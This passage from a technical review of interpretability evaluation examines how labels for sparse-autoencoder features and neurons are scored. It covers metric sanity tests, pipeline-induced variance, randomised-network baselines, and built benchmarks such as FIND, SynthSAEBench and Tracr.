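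Unmatched marks could also affect comparisons between SAEs. Paulo and colleagues reported that an SAE with 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than one with 16,000 features for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. In a rerun with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, matching the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. But Llama scored the smaller SAE slightly higher with both kinds of marks, so the rerun did not reproduce the published gap.

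A rule without access to the label scores higher than 0.84 on these items, so a fuzzing score of 0.84 does not show that a label is accurate. Differences in score between labels tested on the same items may still be real.

### The effect of pipeline settings

A cue present in every test can raise all the scores together. Other parts of the pipeline change scores from one test to the next. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) compared these changes with the differences between three SAE designs. They varied the corpus, the random draw of activating texts, the explainer model and the wording of the label, using SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

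For every test and both models, these four choices together accounted for more of the variance in scores than the SAE design did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. These shares are approximate, and a small share for the design could mean that the three designs are about equally good. Either way, a small difference in scores between SAEs in two papers is more likely to come from the pipelines than from the SAEs.

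The researchers also measured how consistent each feature's score was, using the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if each feature gets the same score every time and about 0 if a single feature's scores vary as much as scores from different features. The table gives the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
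|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Fuzzing was below 0.5 in every row, which is poor by common standards, and it was the only test whose results changed a lot when the label was paraphrased. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore call it unreliable. It was still the most consistent of the three tests across random draws.

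Low values are partly expected when the corpus changes, because a feature that responds to computer code may have little to respond to on Wikipedia. But the highest-scoring features also changed between two collections of general web text. Even when new examples were drawn at random from the same corpus, where this explanation doesn't apply, the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as random selections would.

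Average scores stayed much steadier. Mean detection scores on Pythia were between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora. Scores from one draw may therefore be good enough to describe a large set of labels, but they are a bad way to choose the best pairs for a benchmark, because many of the top-scoring pairs will have scored well by chance. Comparing labels across runs does not reveal the problem either, since the labels stayed similar even when their scores did not.

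Van der Ben and colleagues suggest checking results by repeating the test with several random draws. They advise caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as they would by chance. They used a single scorer model and one layer of each language model, so other setups may be more or less stable. Their method cannot detect the cues that Chen found, because a cue that is the same in every run adds no variance.

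### SAEs trained on random networks

Paulo and colleagues had used an SAE with random weights as a baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead, replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on the models' activations, and labelled and tested 100 features from each SAE in the usual way.

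In many cases the fuzzing scores were close to those for SAEs trained on the real models. The gap narrowed as model size increased, and the scores overlapped for the largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters. Only a control condition scored near chance. In that condition, each occurrence of a word started with a fresh random vector, so the input did not show that two occurrences were the same word.

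The control suggests that the high scores come from features that respond to single words, which are the easiest kind to label and test. An SAE can learn such features even from a random network, because the network gives the same word a similar vector each time. Examples from the random models include features for "papers", "trainers" and "small".

Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation spreads across different tokens using its entropy, which is zero if all the activation falls on one token and grows as it spreads. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, and some features were active on many different tokens and still had labels that scored well. In the random models, entropy stayed low, and features that responded to more varied tokens tended to have lower scores. Average label scores don't show this difference between trained and random models.

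One possible reply is that the SAEs were right, because random networks still carry structure from the text. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few ingredients, such as the words present, each with its own direction. In matrix form, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros and the columns of D are the directions. A layer with random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. Only the directions have changed, and z is the same, so an SAE can still find the ingredients. Real networks also have non-linear steps, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, the structure seemed to survive these steps and perhaps became clearer. The researchers leave open whether random networks mainly preserve such structure or add to it.

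If the reply is correct, the label "papers" accurately describes what activates a feature of a random network, and the pair could fairly be used to test whether a describer can name a unit. The only mistake would be to conclude that the model had learned the concept. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not prove that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones.

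### SAEs with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, each feature's decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point throughout training. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of the 73,728 directions could come that close to a given concept's true direction is practically zero. Even so, labels for these features averaged 0.88 in a test like detection, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE.

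The first version could score highly because a label's score depends only on when the feature activates, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was free to learn. In another version, Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions at random and trained the rest, which is a stricter test of the labels. Only about 30% of those features had labels that scored above 0.7, so the first version's high scores do not show that labels fit random activation patterns as well as learned ones. But a good label for a feature's activations is still no evidence that the feature's decoder direction represents the concept. This matters for steering, which adds that direction to a model's activations to change the output.

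Korznikov and colleagues confirmed the problem with directions on artificial data. They generated activation vectors from 3,200 known directions, some used much more often than others, and trained four SAE designs on these vectors. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequently used. The fourth recovered 43%. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

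## Output neurons with known classes, and the choice of score

A classifier's output neurons have known labels. An image classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has one output neuron per class. Training pushed the "flamingo" neuron to activate on flamingos and stay inactive on everything else, so its label follows from the training task and nobody has to infer it from examples.

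Output neurons whose classes are already known are useful for testing the scores that researchers use to judge labels. There are many such scores, including F1, IoU and correlation, and they often disagree. A good score should be higher for a neuron's correct label than for wrong ones, and researchers can check this on output neurons because they know the correct label. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores this way.

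### Units trained to detect a concept

The output layer of a language model has one neuron for each token in its vocabulary, and each neuron activates when the model predicts that its token comes next. The neuron's label is that token, whose occurrences can be found in any text. Oikarinen and colleagues used two GPT-2 models and kept only the neurons for the 500 most common tokens, so that each token occurred often enough in a sample of 204,800 tokens.

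They also used units trained on finer concepts. A concept-bottleneck model has a layer of neurons trained to detect a list of concepts, and it classifies inputs using only those neurons. Theirs detected 112 annotated attributes of birds, such as wing colour, with 96.75% accuracy. They also trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers that read the activations of an existing network, on the same attributes and reached 89.76%. High accuracy is easy to reach for attributes that few of the birds have, so both figures are less impressive than they look.

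Two of the eight settings in the first experiment used hidden neurons of image classifiers. These neurons have no known labels, so Oikarinen and colleagues treated the class or broader category with the highest IoU as correct. This choice somewhat favours IoU and F1, because false labels are more likely to lower an IoU that starts out high.

### Deleting labels and adding false ones

A score should fall when a label gets worse. The missing-labels test makes a label too narrow by deleting about half of the concept's marks at random:

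c⁻ᵢ = cᵢ with probability ½, otherwise 0

The extra-labels test makes it too broad by adding about as many false marks as there are true ones. If L of the n inputs have the label, then

c⁺ᵢ = 1 if cᵢ = 1, otherwise 1 with probability L / (n − L)

For each neuron, the researchers compute the change in the score s:

Δs = s(a, c⁻) − s(a, c) or s(a, c⁺) − s(a, c)

They rescale every score to run from 0 to 1 and count a neuron as a success if Δs is below −0.001. To pass, a score must succeed for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on average over the eight settings and also for simulated ideal neurons that activate exactly when their concept is present.

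The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random activating input has a higher label value than a random inactive one, with ties counting half. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall. The table gives the share of neurons for which each score fell.

| Score | Missing labels, real neurons | Missing labels, ideal neurons | Extra labels, real neurons | Extra labels, ideal neurons | Result |
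|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% | pass |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% | pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | pass |
| Recall | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% | fail |
| AUC | 95% | 100% | 59% | 60% | fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 88% | 100% | 60% | 44% | fail |
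| Precision | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% | fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 60% | 70% | 70% | fail |

Only the first five of the 18 scores passed. Recall can never fall in the extra-labels test, because every activating input that had the label still has it. Deleting labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so on real neurons precision falls about half the time, by chance.

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most mistakes in real labels resemble one of these two changes. The label "bird" is too broad for a neuron that responds only to flying birds, and "cat" is too narrow for a polysemantic neuron that responds to cats and cars. To check that random marks are a fair substitute for real mistakes, they repeated the tests on ImageNet with broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The same scores passed and failed, although AUC's success rate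 in the extra-labels test rose from 17% to 52% of neurons. A real broader category often more than doubles the number of marked images, which makes the error easier to detect.

One weak result is not visible in the averages. When labels were missing, F1 and IoU fell in only 57% of cases for the output neurons of a network trained to recognise scenes. The activation threshold may be the cause. If far fewer inputs pass the threshold than have the label, deleting half the labels roughly halves both the numerator and the denominator of F1, which then behaves like precision. Correlation needs no threshold and succeeded on at least 97% of neurons in every setting.

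### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Most of the failures occur when a concept is rare. Suppose that a probe dataset has 10,000 images and that a neuron activates exactly on those showing its concept, so that every score starts at 1. The table shows each score after the two changes, for a concept that appears in 2,000 images and for one that appears in only 10 images.

| Score | Extra labels, 2,000 images | Extra labels, 10 images | Missing labels, 2,000 images | Missing labels, 10 images |
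|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.9995 |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

For the rare concept, ten false marks make half of all the marks wrong but affect only ten of the 9,990 images without the concept, so accuracy and AUC barely fall. F1 and IoU exclude images that are neither marked nor activating, so they fall as far as they do for the common concept.

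AUC still falls slightly in this example, so ranking labels by AUC would put the right one first. The failures therefore depend partly on the required drop of 0.001. For one ImageNet classifier, AUC succeeded on 85% of neurons in the extra-labels test when the required drop was 0.0001, but on only 12% when it was 0.01. But whatever drop is required, a rare enough concept will produce a smaller one. Real activations are also noisy, and noise can easily hide a difference of 0.0005. For SAE features, which often activate even more rarely, the difference would be smaller still.

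The results for the bird attributes support this explanation. Each attribute appears in at least 5% of the pictures, and AUC passed the extra-labels test on more than 90% of the neurons for these attributes. It passed on 30% of the ImageNet output neurons, whose classes each make up 0.1% of the images.

AUC can also score the unit as a detector for the concept, which reverses its weakness. It is then sensitive to false labels but hardly reacts to missing ones, and in the missing-labels test it decreased for only 53% of real neurons. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) still uses this version to score labels for language-model features. Its "clarity" score is a rescaled AUC that compares a feature's activations on generated and random texts, although the paper adds other tests that penalise narrow labels. Oikarinen and colleagues found that the harmonic mean of the two versions of AUC passes both tests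 on ideal neurons.

Rare concepts also explain why correlation fails with top-and-random sampling. As in Huang and colleagues' example of "the years 2000 and 2001", the few random inputs seldom include one that shows a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the most strongly activating 0.2% and 25 at random. For ideal neurons that activate on one input in a thousand, the correlation score fell in only 2.7% of extra-labels trials.

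Oversampling strong activations is harmless if the calculation corrects for it, as importance sampling does in the study with crowd workers. Oikarinen and colleagues found that importance sampling saves many ratings even when it chooses images using only the neuron's activation, without SigLIP's guesses.

Even a suitable score is hard to estimate if few inputs contain the concept. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on the error. With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most

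√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ) for accuracy

√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) ) for AUC with the unit as detector

where ρ is the share of inputs with the concept. For 10,000 inputs and δ = 5%, the limit for accuracy is 0.014. The limit for AUC is 0.034 if the concept appears in 20% of inputs, but 0.43 if it appears in 0.1%, which is almost no guarantee at all, since guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. These are worst cases, and actual errors are usually smaller.

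In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy stabilized fastest of the five scores tested, for both a common and a rare concept. That is a poor reason to choose it, since it barely changes when the label for a rare concept is wrong. A better way to get a stable score is to use a larger probe dataset with more examples of the concept. The number of candidate labels also matters, because keeping the same confidence for 1,000 candidates at once requires confidence limits about 70% wider than for one.

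### Ranking right labels above wrong ones

Both tests compare a correct label with a corrupted copy of it. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether scores can distinguish correct labels from many other candidates. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a label. With 1,000 classes, this gives about a million pairs, of which only about 1,000 are correct. They then ranked the pairs by score and measured the area under the precision-recall curve for finding the correct ones. This area is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one, and close to 0 for random guessing.

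This experiment had ten settings and no hidden neurons. (The caption of the summary table gives the number as eight, but the table's averages match the ten settings in the detailed results.) The table below also gives the results for one ImageNet classifier, first with its 1,000 classes and then with 400 broader categories added, each with its own neuron and label. The mean activation difference is a unit's average activation on labelled inputs minus its average on the others.

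| Score | Average of ten settings | ImageNet, classes only | ImageNet, with broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
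| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

The five scores that passed the earlier tests also did best here, but precision did almost as well as F1 despite failing one of those tests. Scores that use the full range of activations generally did better than those that need a threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that thresholding discards information and that no single threshold suits every neuron.

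The ImageNet results depend on which wrong labels the dataset includes. With only the 1,000 classes, all the scores in the table look perfect, including recall, because each image has one class and no wrong label covers a neuron's activating images. Once "dog" is added to the individual breeds, recall doesn't distinguish a breed neuron's correct label from "dog". To reveal a bias towards broad or narrow labels, a dataset of known units therefore needs some labels that are slightly too broad and some that are slightly too narrow.

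The best score also depends on whether humans or a model label the concepts. In three settings, SigLIP supplied the labels instead of human annotators, and the area under the precision-recall curve was the best score in all three. With broader categories included, correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.70 when SigLIP supplied the labels. Correlation is the best general choice in these results, but not always the best for labels made by a model.

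### From output neurons to hidden ones

An output neuron approximates its class. The "flamingo" neuron was trained to activate on flamingos, but it may also respond to other pink birds in shallow water. Its known label is the concept it was supposed to learn, so if it learned something else, a score that ranks another label higher may be right.

For the same bird attributes, correlation reached 0.89 on the neurons of the concept-bottleneck model but only 0.47 on the less accurate linear probes, where no other score did better. Perhaps all the scores work poorly on the probes, but some of the probes may also have learned a neighbouring attribute, just as the "horse" classifiers of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had partly learned the surroundings of horses.

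Hidden neurons probably correspond even less closely to a single concept, as the low correlations in the study with crowd workers suggest. When Oikarinen and colleagues let one method combine about four class labels per neuron instead of using one, its correlation on ResNet-50, estimated with SigLIP, rose from 0.18 to 0.29. A ranking of scores based on neurons with one clear meaning may not hold for hidden neurons, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying on it too strongly. They are more confident in the missing-labels and extra-labels tests, because the effect of rare concepts follows from the formulas and doesn't depend on the kind of unit.

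A good score must pass those tests, but passing them is not enough. Cosine similarity passed both and came second in the ranking, yet it depends on a neuron's average activation. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in the concept-bottleneck model, cosine similarity's ranking result dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while the results for all the other scores stayed the same. The added constant has no functional importance, because the next layer can cancel it out. Correlation avoids this problem because it is cosine similarity computed after subtracting the means.

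### Class names as an answer key for new methods

New labelling methods still use output neurons to show that their labels are accurate. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups the image regions that most activate a neuron and picks matching concepts from a list. An image generator then draws each concept, and the method discards concepts whose images rarely activate the neuron.

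To measure accuracy, Ji and colleagues label a classifier's output neurons and compare each label with the class name. The score is the cosine similarity between vectors for the label and the class name, computed separately with two models. On ResNet-50, with a list of common words, Ji and colleagues' method scored 0.791 with the first model and 0.455 with the second, while an older method, CLIP-Dissect, scored 0.787 and 0.446. With Broden's concepts as the list, CLIP-Dissect scored slightly higher with both models. The range of scores is also narrow, since a version of the new method without its three main steps still reached 0.67 with the first model. Differences of less than 0.01 are therefore weak evidence that either method is better.

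Similarity to a class name also measures only the wording of a label, not how well it predicts activations. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be used to judge labels for hidden neurons. For these neurons, they report the share of generated images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images. Their labels reached 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, and they base their main claim of an improvement of about 1.5 times on this difference.

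This activation rate is a form of precision, so a label that is too narrow can get a perfect score. The comparison also favours the new method, which discards labels with a below-average activation rate and averages the rest. Without this step its rate was 73%, so nearly half of its lead comes from selecting labels by the same measure used to evaluate them.

Labelling methods can also be tested directly on hidden neurons, without class names, as Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) did in *LINE*. They used AUC and the mean activation difference on generated images, and added correlation over ordinary images because neither of the first two scores passes both sanity tests. Their method had the best average on all three scores across six networks, although a software bug affected a competitor, Describe-and-Dissect, on two of the networks.

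On the two networks trained to recognise scenes, the best labelling method depended on the score. For ResNet-50, LINE had a higher AUC than Describe-and-Dissect (0.94 against 0.84) but a lower correlation (0.036 against 0.057). All the average correlations in the study were below 0.1, so even the best method's labels explained little of what the neurons do.

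## Functions, networks and activations built with a known answer

Hidden neurons have no class names to serve as labels, so some researchers build their own test cases. They write a description first, then make a function, network or set of activation vectors that fits it.

### The functions in FIND

Schwettmann and colleagues' benchmark FIND consists of 2,275 small programs, of which 1,000 take numbers, 1,000 take strings of letters, and 275 take words and respond to their meaning. A method under test can run each program on any input but can't see the code.

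The basic number functions include straight lines, sine waves and square roots. The researchers made some of them harder by combining two functions, adding random noise, replacing the output with noise over one interval, or training a small neural network to imitate the function. Most string functions chain several operations. One reverses a word and replaces "a" with "b", so "apple" becomes "elppb".

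The word functions are the most like units in a network. Of these, 140 respond to one concept, and 60 respond to either of two concepts, like a polysemantic neuron. The other 75 apply a factual relation, such as from a gemstone to its colour, and 50 of those 75 have a built-in exception.

No program could list every word connected with a concept such as road transport, so a language model called Vicuna-13B does the work. It receives a word and an instruction to answer 1 if the word is related to the concept and 0 if not. The function's output is

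s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers.

The label is therefore correct only if Vicuna follows the instruction. To check this, Schwettmann and colleagues had people list ten related words for each concept. The functions' outputs averaged 0.85 on these words and 0.08 on words for other concepts. Some functions did much worse, such as the one for "hiking", which averaged only 0.38 on its own words. The function for "the relationship of an element to its class" averaged 0.89 on its own words but also 0.71 on unrelated ones. If a method described this function as responding to almost any word, the description would fit the function's behaviour well but would not match its label.

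### How an agent investigates a function

The researchers tested language models as agents that choose their own inputs, look at the outputs and then decide what to try next. GPT-4's investigation of the road transport function took four rounds:

1. It tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". Only "car" had a high output (0.98).
2. It tried four words for emotions, along with "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (0.001).
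3. It tried more forms of transport and some unrelated words. "Bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost zero.
4. It tried "motorcycle" (0.95), "scooter" (0.54), "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship". The last three scored close to zero.

GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This is nearly right but a little too broad, because it includes trains.

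### How FIND marks the answers

For word functions, a judge model reads the agent's description and chooses which of three words fits it. One word belongs to the function's concept and the other two come from other functions. The judge does this ten times, and random guessing would be right a third of the time. For relations and string functions, the judge chooses between input-output pairs instead of words.

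The judge is a version of Vicuna that Schwettmann and colleagues trained for this task. Given the true descriptions, it chose correctly at least 95% of the time, although its training had included true descriptions of the same functions. Its agreement with human judges is better evidence, as their scores for GPT-4's descriptions had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with its own.

This test is lenient towards labels that are slightly too broad. It would reveal the error in "ground transportation" only if one of the wrong answers were a word such as "locomotive". FIND has a function for rail transport, but if the wrong answers come evenly from the other 139 single-concept functions, a rail word will appear in only about one in seven sets of ten questions. Schwettmann and colleagues also tried having GPT-4 compare descriptions directly, but it treated "transportation" and "road transportation"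 as the same.

For number functions, the agent also writes code, which passes if its normalised squared error is below 0.1:

error = mean of (f(x) − g(x))² / mean of f(x)²

Here f is the true function, g is the agent's code, and x runs from −128 to 128. This test can also miss mistakes. One function stays at 9.7, drops steeply around x = 5.7 and then stays at 0.7. GPT-4's queries returned 8.05 at x = 5 and 3.81 at x = 6, but its code placed the drop between −6 and 0. The two functions differ on only a small part of the range, so the error works out at about 0.04 and the code would pass.

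### What the 2023 models got right and wrong

The researchers compared three ways of describing word functions. In the first, the agent chose all its inputs. In the second, which imitates methods such as MILAN, the model received the outputs for ten fixed words, two of them related to the concept, and could not run experiments. In the third, the agent received the ten words and could then experiment. The table shows how often the judge chose correctly.

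| Model | Concepts: own inputs | Concepts: fixed words | Concepts: both | Relations: own inputs | Relations: fixed words | Relations: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Agents that chose their own inputs often failed to find any word that activated the function. They tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function for arachnids. Starting with two related words solved most of this problem. Llama 2 often made up outputs instead of running the function.

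Even GPT-4 almost never found the exceptions built into relations. It would describe a function as mapping countries to capitals without noticing that it returned "undefined" for one continent. Only two of the ten test questions concern the exception, so a description that misses it can still score at least 0.8. Descriptions of relations with exceptions scored slightly higher than those of relations without them.

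The choice of test mattered about as much as the choice of model. For string functions, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82 with the judge, but its code reproduced the functions' outputs only 23% of the time. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) reports a similar problem in another set of hidden systems, comparing how well models describe a system with how well they predict its outputs. As the systems became more complex, the two measures followed similar trends for programs but different ones for formal languages and equations.

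### Later agents

These results are from 2023, and the models are long out of date. GPT-4 interacted with a function only about four times on average before giving its answer. Later agents experiment for much longer. In *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), an agent writes code that fits two examples, then chooses two more and revises the code if it fails on them. It repeats this for up to 50 rounds, stopping early if the code passes five in a row.

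*ChiProgramBench* (2026) sets a much harder task, in which agents rebuild a hidden electronic circuit by experimenting on its pins. Claude Opus 5.5 fully succeeded in 21 of 54 trials and GPT-6 Astra in 20. They typically worked for about five hours and ran around 50 commands to test the circuit, each of which could cover many inputs. FIND's functions are far simpler, so current agents would probably do much better on them than GPT-4 did. It is less clear whether they would also find the small exceptions, which requires testing the right inputs.

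### Artificial neurons for language and vision

OpenAI made a smaller set of test cases, the neuron puzzles, for its work on labelling GPT-2 neurons. Each of the 19 puzzles pairs a known description with activations designed by hand to fit it, without using a network. The explainer receives the activations in the same form as those of a real neuron and has to work out the description.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) used the puzzles to compare five ways of showing activations to an explainer. Lee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between vectors for the explainer's label and the true description. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainers, all ten averages were between 0.84 and 0.87. They describe the differences as on the edge of statistical significance.

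The similarity score is also hard to interpret. For random GPT-2 neurons, most of which have poor labels, the similarity between GPT-3.5's labels and OpenAI's was 0.82 to 0.85. A score of 0.85 on a puzzle may therefore be weak evidence that the explainer solved it. Scores from a test like FIND's, in which a judge uses the label to choose between inputs, would be easier to interpret.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) describes MAIA, an agent that investigates vision models, and a set of artificial neurons that respond to images. The neurons use a detector that can look for anything named in a text prompt. If the prompt is "tulip", the neuron activates when the detector finds a tulip. MAIA can generate and edit images to test its hypotheses, so it could remove the tulip from a picture and see whether the activation disappears. As with Vicuna in FIND, if the detector makes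 an error, the label is wrong for that image.

### Activation vectors made from known directions

FIND tests whether a method can describe a given unit, while *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests whether an SAE can find the right units. It generates activation vectors by adding up known directions, which the SAE then has to recover. The standard version has 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space.

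The directions start out random, and the researchers then adjust them to reduce their overlap. Each vector is made in four steps:

1. Decide which features are active. The program draws a random number gᵢ for each feature, and the feature is active if gᵢ exceeds a threshold τᵢ. The threshold determines how often the feature is active. The random numbers are correlated, so some features tend to appear together.
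2. Give each active feature a strength, cᵢ = max(0, μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ), where εᵢ is random noise. The average strength μᵢ is between 4 and 5.
3. Apply a hierarchy. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active too, and it is stronger when the parent is stronger. At most one child of each parent can be active at a time.
4. Add up the directions, each multiplied by its strength, along with a constant offset: a = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …

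The result has the same form as the sum an SAE learns, so a perfect SAE would recover the directions d and strengths c. About 34 features are active in each vector. Feature frequencies follow a power law, with a few common features and many rare ones. The hierarchy has 128 trees covering 10,880 features.

The names "dog" and "golden retriever" are only illustrations. The features in SynthSAEBench are random directions without any human meaning, and they come with no texts or images that an explainer could use to describe them. The benchmark can therefore show whether an SAE recovers the true features, but not whether anyone can name them.

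### Measuring recovery

Researchers who know the true features can measure three things separately. One is explained variance, which is how closely the SAE reconstructs the vectors, and researchers can also calculate it for real models. The other two measures require knowing the true features.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the SAE has found the right directions. It pairs each SAE direction with a different true direction to maximize total cosine similarity, then averages the similarities of the pairs. Random directions would score only around 0.15. F1 measures whether the SAE's features are active at the right times, by treating each one as a detector for the closest true feature.

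Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs, each with 4,096 features. Matryoshka SAEs, which are also trained to reconstruct each vector from only the first part of their dictionary, had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed the vectors poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each before choosing the next, reconstructed the vectors best but recovered the true features badly. Two widely used designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, performed almost the same.

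The highest F1 of any SAE design was about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained on the true answers reached 0.97. The vectors therefore contained the information in a form that a linear classifier could read, but the SAEs did not fully separate it. Allowing more SAE features to be active at once let the SAEs detect more of the true features, but also produced more false detections.

The researchers then varied the number of dimensions, since the same number of directions overlap more in a smaller space. With more overlap, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the vectors better but recovered fewer of the true features. The SAEs seem to have reduced the reconstruction error by using accidental overlaps between directions. On a real model, where only the reconstruction can be measured, the SAEs would have appeared to improve.

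### Checking other benchmarks against the true features

Researchers can also use known features to test the scores they apply to SAEs, much as they can use output neurons to test scores for labels. Chanin (2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) trained 35 SAEs on these artificial vectors and compared three scores from SAEBench with the true quality of each SAE. He included a perfect SAE, made from the true directions, as a reference.

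Sparse probing, which measures how well a few SAE features can detect a concept, had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with MCC on features the SAEs could be expected to learn. Spurious correlation removal, which measures whether deleting SAE features removes a bias from a classifier, ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with MCC at its usual setting. Chanin recommends against using the last two scores. He couldn't test automated interpretability scores this way, because they require features whose meaning a language model can describe.

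### Different recipes, different winners

Other artificial datasets lead to different conclusions about the same designs. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial vectors with 100 dimensions and about 20 active features at a time, with no correlations or hierarchy among the features. In a version where all features were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although Matryoshka SAEs were the best design in SynthSAEBench. BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true directions, yet it explained about two thirds of the variance.

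Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did well because it strictly limits the number of active features in every vector. Matryoshka SAEs may do better in SynthSAEBench because the benchmark's features have a hierarchy, and the design of Matryoshka SAEs encourages them to learn general features before specific ones. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, and their SAEs had fewer features than the data, so the hierarchy may not be the only reason.

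Recovery also depends on how many features are active at once. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), each vector is the sum of only three directions out of 4,096, and a new training algorithm recovers nearly all the directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SAEs generally fail to recover all the true features unless very few are active at a time. A high recovery rate may therefore be due as much to easy data as to a good method.

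### Compiled programs

Researchers can also build a whole network that carries out a known algorithm. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The paper compares ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at familiar shapes. With compiled networks, researchers can test interpretability methods on a structure they already know.

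Compiled weights differ from trained ones, so *InterpBench* (2024) uses 85 transformers trained to follow the structure of compiled programs, and one that follows a simplified version of an algorithm researchers had found in GPT-2. The labels identify which step of the program each attention head or feed-forward layer carries out. The networks are therefore useful for testing methods that search for the component that performs a given step, but less useful for testing concept labels, because a step such as "compare two positions" is not a property of the input like "striped".

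### Whether built systems are realistic enough

The main objection to all of these datasets is that built systems may be simpler than trained ones, or organised differently, which can make a method look better than it is. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to read the weights of a compiled network and write out the original program. More than 70% of its programs did the same thing as the original, and more than 30% were exact copies. Thurnherr and Riesen attribute these results to the simple form of compiled weights, so the method might well fail on a network trained in the usual way.

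SynthSAEBench has a similar limitation. It assumes every feature is a direction, and its makers acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly those features correlate. Real networks may also have properties that no one has thought to include in the benchmark.

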